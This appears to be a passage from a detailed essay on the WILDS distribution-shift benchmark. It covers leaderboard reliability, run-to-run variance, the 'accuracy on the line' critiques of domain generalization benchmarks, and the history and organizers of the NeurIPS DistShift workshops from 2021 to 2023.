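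Some recent results can't go in the same table. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports plain accuracy for iWildCam and FMoW, while WILDS uses macro F1 for iWildCam and worst-region accuracy for FMoW. It also describes the FMoW test images as coming from 17 countries absent from training, whereas the official WILDS split is by year.

### The present state of the leaderboard

The WILDS team still describes the benchmark as "under active development," but there are few signs of it. The website presents version 2.0 as the latest update, and the public code had last changed on January 26, 2024, according to an Ecosyste.ms record from April 2025. The leaderboard's last entry could have a different date, since the team could add a score without changing the code.

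Researchers still use the datasets, though activity around the software has died down. They often publish their own comparison tables, choosing their own networks, metrics and competing methods. The leaderboard was meant to hold those choices constant.

### Chance, tuning and pretraining data

Even under the official rules, a higher place doesn't always mean a better method. The problem is worst on Camelyon17, where the ERM baseline has a standard deviation of 6.4 points. At that level, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 9 points, which falls to about 3 when comparing averages of ten runs. If twenty equally good methods each had ten runs, luck alone would put the first-place score almost 4 points above that method's true accuracy on average.

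Because of this variation, WILDS advises developers not to rely on Camelyon17 alone when they try out new methods. More runs help with the randomness of training, but the result still depends on a single test hospital.

Tuning can also decide a ranking. In 2021, *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reported that minor changes to the training settings improved the FMoW baseline by a relatively large margin. A new method that beats the original baseline by a few points may therefore owe its lead to more careful tuning. The same paper found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam. Settings chosen on the validation set, as the rules require, may therefore do poorly on the test cameras, and a developer who uses the test set to choose them gains an unfair advantage.

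It is also unclear whether the test domains are new to large pretrained models. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, and several WILDS datasets draw on images that were already public, so CLIP may have seen photos from a test camera during pretraining. CLIP does badly on both iWildCam and FMoW without fine-tuning, so it probably didn't memorize the answers. But it could still have become familiar with a landscape or a type of satellite image without learning the right labels.

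### Accuracy on the line

A method can also raise its OOD score simply by producing a better model overall. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper whose nine authors include Sagawa, Koh and Liang, found that OOD performance rose almost linearly with ID performance across a wide range of models. This relationship held on FMoW and iWildCam as well as on standard image datasets.

The line appears after a transformation of the scores. In the version used by later critics, every model $f$ in the comparison satisfies

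$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon$$

where $a$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so progress near the top of the scale counts for more.

If the models' OOD scores rise linearly with their ID scores, the models rank in nearly the same order on both. A method makes a model more robust to the shift only if it raises the model's OOD score above the level predicted from its ID score. Koh and colleagues therefore ask developers to report both scores.

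Most of FLYP's OOD improvement over the original ERM baseline on iWildCam comes from recognizing animals better in general. Wizwand's *Wildlife Species Classification on WILDS-iWildCam ID (test)* lists FLYP's ID score as 59.9. FLYP scores 15.0 points higher than the baseline OOD and 12.9 points higher ID, so the gap between ID and OOD scores fell only from 16.0 to 13.9.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) provides similar evidence from outside WILDS. It tests image classifiers on changes that gradually grow stronger. Larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but once the analysis controlled for ID accuracy, size correlated mildly negatively with OOD accuracy (−0.36) in the one model family examined.

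### Do these benchmarks test robustness at all?

The straight line is puzzling if models often rely on shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow. Like the colors in Colored MNIST, this shortcut raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it when the pattern reverses. If models depend on the shortcut to different degrees, those with the best ID scores should have the worst OOD scores, and the line should slope downward.

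In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this to criticize the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal a model's reliance on such shortcuts, and show that a strong positive correlation should not appear when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined have one. They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for judging methods that aim to remove shortcuts, and that ERM's good results on them are no evidence against such methods. A later version of the abstract recommends building future tests from real events that changed the data, such as a pandemic.

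How damaging this is depends on what one uses WILDS for. A hospital choosing a tumor classifier wants high accuracy on its own slides and has no reason to care whether the improvement also shows up elsewhere, so a positive correlation is good news. The correlation is a problem for anyone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of methods for removing shortcuts, which is roughly what CORAL and IRM are supposed to be.

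A second 2025 paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, suggests that the shortcuts may do harm that the average conceals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who include WILDS author Sara Beery, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then searched for a subset of the test examples on which the models with higher ID accuracy did worse.

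The subsets were large, covering about 25% and 40% of the patches in the two Camelyon17 hospitals outside the training data and about half of the comments in CivilComments. The correlation was positive on each full test set.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked their subsets on models that had played no part in the search, because anyone who searches through enough examples will find a subset with the wanted pattern. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples showed only a weak one, so general difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. However, their threshold was modest, since a correlation of −0.3 was enough to count. Their clearest example of a medically recognizable group comes from chest X-rays, which are not part of WILDS. Models that improved overall on the X-rays got worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining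 around the lungs.

The preprint says the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, while the version published at NeurIPS says it "can be an artifact."

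## Convening the DistShift workshops

Olawale Salaudeen, the lead author of both critical papers from 2025, presented a poster on domain generalization at the first DistShift workshop in December 2021. In the same session, the researchers who showed that minor tuning could improve a WILDS baseline presented their poster, and the WILDS team presented one on version 2.0. Several WILDS authors had helped organize the workshop.

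### The organizers

The table lists everyone who organized an edition, according to the calls for papers from NeurIPS (2021) and NeurIPS (2022) and a post by Sugiyama (2023), *NeurIPS 2023 Workshop on Distribution Shifts*. "Author" means a co-author of the 2021 WILDS paper, "Adviser" means someone its authors thank in it for advice, and "2.0 author" means someone who joined them for the version 2.0 paper.

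| Organizer | Affiliation when first an organizer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Role in WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiori Sagawa | Stanford | Yes | Yes | Yes | Author |
| Pang Wei Koh | Stanford | Yes | Yes | Yes | Author |
| Hongseok Namkoong | Columbia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adviser |
| Fanny Yang | ETH Zurich | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Yes | – | – | Author |
| Sergey Levine | UC Berkeley | Yes | – | – | Author |
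| Kate Saenko | Boston University | Yes | – | – | Adviser, 2.0 author |
| Sarah Bird | Microsoft | Yes | – | – | Adviser |
| Jiashi Feng | National University of Singapore | Yes | – | – | – |
| Chelsea Finn | Stanford | – | Yes | – | Author |
| Jonas Peters | University of Copenhagen | – | Yes | – | – |
| Masashi Sugiyama | RIKEN and University of Tokyo | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Becca Roelofs | Google | – | Yes | Yes | – |
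| Jacob Eisenstein | Google | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Yoonho Lee | Stanford | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Stanford | – | – | Yes | Adviser, 2.0 author |

Seven of the nine organizers in 2021 had some part in the WILDS paper, four as authors and three as advisers. Advising is a fairly loose tie, since Koh and colleagues thank 61 people. Saenko and Hashimoto became more closely involved as authors of the published 2.0 paper, according to dblp. The WILDS website no longer lists them in its acknowledgments, presumably for that reason.

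Yang and Feng did not co-author the 2021 paper and are not among the 61. Yang's interests were still close to the benchmark's subject. At the first workshop, she and two colleagues presented a poster on raising worst-group accuracy without group labels, a problem that Sagawa, Koh and Liang also worked on that year.

Only Sagawa, Koh, Yang and Namkoong stayed on as organizers for 2022. Three of the six newcomers, Finn, Peters and Sugiyama, had been invited speakers the year before. The other three, Roelofs, Eisenstein and Lee, had not been on the 2021 program. Lee co-wrote a 2022 workshop paper on fine-tuning with Finn and Liang. Hashimoto, a panelist in 2021, became an organizer in 2023. Four of the ten organizers in 2022 and four of the nine in 2023 had worked on WILDS. Liang organized only the first workshop but continued to co-write papers for later ones.

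### Papers, mentors and speakers

The organizers limited submissions to four pages, excluding references and supplementary material, according to NeurIPS (2021). Reviewing was double-blind. The workshop had no official proceedings, so authors could submit the same work to a full conference. The organizers also allowed papers that had recently appeared in other fields, such as statistics.

These rules suited a hospital researcher with an early result better than a leaderboard did, because a leaderboard entry needs a method that produces a score. On the workshop's 2021 website, *Connecting Methods and Applications*, the organizers told authors that they could describe a shift and its effects without proposing a new algorithm.

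In 2021 the organizers also ran a mentorship program, modeled on one at ML4H, a workshop on machine learning for health. Authors with at most one paper at a machine learning conference could apply for a mentor who had the equivalent of two or more such papers. The mentor would comment on a draft by October 3, five days before the submission deadline, and give career advice. Authors could take part even if the reviewers rejected their paper.

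The first workshop took place online and lasted nine hours, with seven invited talks, four short talks on selected papers and a two-hour poster session. Sagawa opened it, and Yang, Namkoong and Koh moderated the discussions. The organizers brought together specialists in particular applications and researchers who develop methods. Ernest Mwebaze, who works on AI for social good in Uganda, and Suchi Saria, who works on machine learning in health care, joined a discussion with Aleksander Madry, who studies robustness at MIT. The closing panel included Andrew Beck, a pathologist who co-founded PathAI.

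Four of the eleven invited speakers and panelists in 2021 had ties to WILDS. Finn was an author of the benchmark, and Madry, Beck and Hashimoto were among its advisers. In 2022 only one of eight had such a tie, the WILDS author Sara Beery. The 85 reviewers in 2021 included seven WILDS authors. Ishaan Gulrajani, whose DomainBed study had found that special methods did no better than ERM, was also a reviewer that year.

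The 2021 NeurIPS program lists 85 posters. The workshop moved to New Orleans in 2022 and accepted 96 papers, according to NeurIPS (2022). The 2023 website gives no total. The organizers kept submissions and reviews private in 2021, and an acceptance rate can't be calculated without a count of submissions.

### The calls for papers compared with the benchmark

For its first two years, the workshop was subtitled "Connecting Methods and Applications," and the call on its website hardly changed. The call overlaps heavily with the WILDS paper, but the organizers also asked for many things the benchmark lacked.

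| Topic | WILDS paper, 2021 | Workshop calls, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring shifts | A condition for every dataset | Of special interest |
| Subpopulation shift | One dataset, and part of four others | Especially welcome in new benchmarks |
| Unlabeled data from the new domain | A possible extension, added in version 2.0 | Invited, as domain adaptation |
| Education | No dataset | Especially welcome |
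| Robotics | Driving photos tested and left out | Named as an affected field |
| Criminal justice | Police stops tested and left out | Named as an affected field |
| Training and test data | Fixed sets | Also data that change continually |
| Feedback between model and data | Outside the scope | Invited |
| Remedies | Mainly training algorithms | Also causal inference, uncertainty estimation and active data collection |

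Koh and colleagues wanted an education dataset. They describe essay-scoring models that rely on essay length, which can be unfair to some groups of students. But student privacy and the commercial ownership of large standardized tests made suitable data hard to find. Workshop participants could discuss the subject without a public dataset.

In 2021 Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician at Northwestern University, spoke about making results more robust by improving a study's design. She studies how experiments generalize, including those on education. For example, a researcher testing a teaching program could recruit schools that resemble the ones where it will be used, instead of the schools that are easiest to reach. This deals with the shift before anyone trains a model. Such work can't improve a score on the main WILDS leaderboard, because every entrant there has to use the same training data.

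Speech recognition was another gap. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognizers make more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, but that evidence came from commercial systems whose training data are not public. Some public speech collections had too few accents, and others consisted of recordings of people reading aloud. In 2022 Alicia Beckford Wassink, who directs a sociolinguistics laboratory at the University of Washington, gave an invited talk on recognition errors from a linguist's point of view.

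The clearest case of a subject outside the benchmark is a 2022 paper by Rohan Taori and Hashimoto on data feedback loops, which the organizers chose for one of six short talks, according to the program from NeurIPS (2022). It deals with models that amplify biases in the data. Suppose that people labeling unclear kitchen photos say the cook is a woman in 60% of cases. A model trained on these labels that always gives the likelier answer will say "woman" every time. If the model supplies half of the labels in the next dataset, the share of "woman" rises to

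$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 100\% = 80\%$$

A model that output "woman" in 60% of cases would leave the share unchanged. In a feedback loop, each domain's next distribution $P_d$ depends on the current model, so a fixed test set can't show what happens after several rounds.

### The turn to foundation models

For 2023 the organizers changed the subtitle to "New Frontiers with Foundation Models." They wrote on the workshop's website (NeurIPS, 2023) that fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several WILDS datasets, but that substantial gaps remained between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. They asked whether the improvement came from, for example, the models' size or the variety of their pretraining data, and whether larger models did worse on some shifts.

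Foundation models also add an earlier shift. Developers pretrain them on broad data, often from the internet, and then adapt them to a narrower task, such as reading medical notes, where the data are different. The organizers described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as an attempt to address this shift.

Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a foundation model may reduce its robustness. For example, a model that has seen many kinds of photos may start to rely on the peculiarities of a few cameras after further training on their images. The organizers asked how to avoid this loss. They also invited work on models that generate text or images, for which WILDS has almost no test, though code completion comes closest.

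Several posters at the 2021 workshop had already dealt with pretrained models, including one on robust fine-tuning by Mitchell Wortsman, Namkoong, Ludwig Schmidt and others. In a short talk in 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training data resemble the test data. That doubt also applies to CLIP's scores on WILDS.

The change of theme also changed the mix of speakers. In 2022, three of the six invited speakers had come from climate science, political science and linguistics. Of the five under the new theme, only Hoifung Poon of Microsoft Research, who spoke on health, focused mainly on an application. Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University, Saenko and Schmidt work on robustness in general, and Peng Cui of Tsinghua University works on causal approaches to it. Sugiyama said that papers without foundation models were still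 welcome.

The last known edition of the workshop was held on December 15, 2023. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Distribution Shifts* lists the same nine organizers as Sugiyama's post. None of them is known to have said whether the series has ended or will continue, and no direct successor is known.

### Evidence that DistShift grew out of WILDS

The best evidence for a direct connection is Koh's (2021) message to WILDS users, *WILDS v2.0 Release*, dated December 12, 2021. It announced the new version and invited readers to see the poster at DistShift the next day. The team evidently timed the release with the workshop in mind, or at least used the workshop to advertise it. But Koh does not say that the workshop came out of the benchmark, and no other organizer is known to have said so.

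The calls for 2021 and 2022 don't mention WILDS. In the version they sent to a mailing list in 2022, the organizers gave four examples of shifts: different hospitals, molecules with different scaffolds, different cameras and different demographics. All four are domains in WILDS. Hospitals and demographics are common examples in the field, but molecular scaffolds are unusual in a general call, so the organizers probably had the benchmark in mind. Their choice of examples in 2022 doesn't show why they started the workshop the year before.

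The WILDS paper offers a possible motive for the workshops. Koh and colleagues discuss fields for which they had no suitable dataset and ask other researchers to contribute some. They also mention a 2020 NeurIPS workshop on education that set aside time to look for large standard datasets. The team therefore knew of a workshop that sought datasets before it helped start DistShift. The fields in the first DistShift call include education, robotics and criminal justice, all of which the paper discusses.

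Sagawa later drew a lesson from WILDS in the abstract of a University of Waterloo seminar, *Distributionally Robust Machine Learning*, where she stressed "anchoring algorithm development to real-world shifts." The lesson also fits the workshop, since connecting methods with applications is a natural way to do that. However, the abstract is about her own research, and the published part does not mention DistShift.

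Only two of the 85 poster titles from DistShift 2021 refer to WILDS, and none of the 96 from 2022 does. Titles are a poor guide to which datasets a paper uses, but these suggest that most authors had a broader subject than the benchmark and that the workshops were not mainly a meeting for its users.

### Other sources of the workshop

Interest in real-world shifts was also growing elsewhere. Malinin, Band and colleagues released *Shifts* (2021), a separate collection of data with real shifts, and Band gave one of the short talks at the first DistShift. In July 2022, ICML hosted a different workshop, *Principles of Distribution Shift (PODS)*, whose stated aim was to discuss which shifts occur in practice and when a model can generalize across them. Its program included a talk on WILDS 2.0. Because the WILDS team also presented the benchmark at other meetings on the subject, a WILDS presentation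 at DistShift is weak evidence that the workshop descended from WILDS.

Some of the ideas are much older than WILDS. Sugiyama, who spoke in 2021 on importance weighting, had co-written a book on learning in changing environments in 2012. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by how much more common such an input is in the test data:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p^{\text{test}}(x_i)}{p^{\text{train}}(x_i)}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

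If night photos make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data, each night photo counts five times and each daytime photo counts about 0.56 times. This weighting helps when only the proportions change. It can't compensate for a kind of image that is absent from training, because there are no examples to weight.

It also has a problem with large neural networks. If a network fits every training example perfectly, the loss on each is zero, and multiplying zero by five changes nothing. Hashimoto and three colleagues discussed this problem in another short talk in 2021. The next year, Mingsheng Long of Tsinghua University spoke on domain adaptation, the wider field that includes much of this work.

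Peters came from causal inference, the study of how to identify causes from data. A causal relationship should still hold when the surroundings change, while a mere correlation may not. Peters spoke in 2021 on statistical tests under distribution shifts. Erin Hartman, a political scientist at Berkeley, spoke in 2022 on when the results of an experiment hold for other people and places.

Saenko was already an established researcher on distribution shift when she advised the WILDS team and helped organize the first workshop. Koh and colleagues cite her 2010 dataset as an early attempt to study shifts in object recognition. In 2016, she and her colleague Sun introduced CORAL, one of the methods in the first WILDS comparison.
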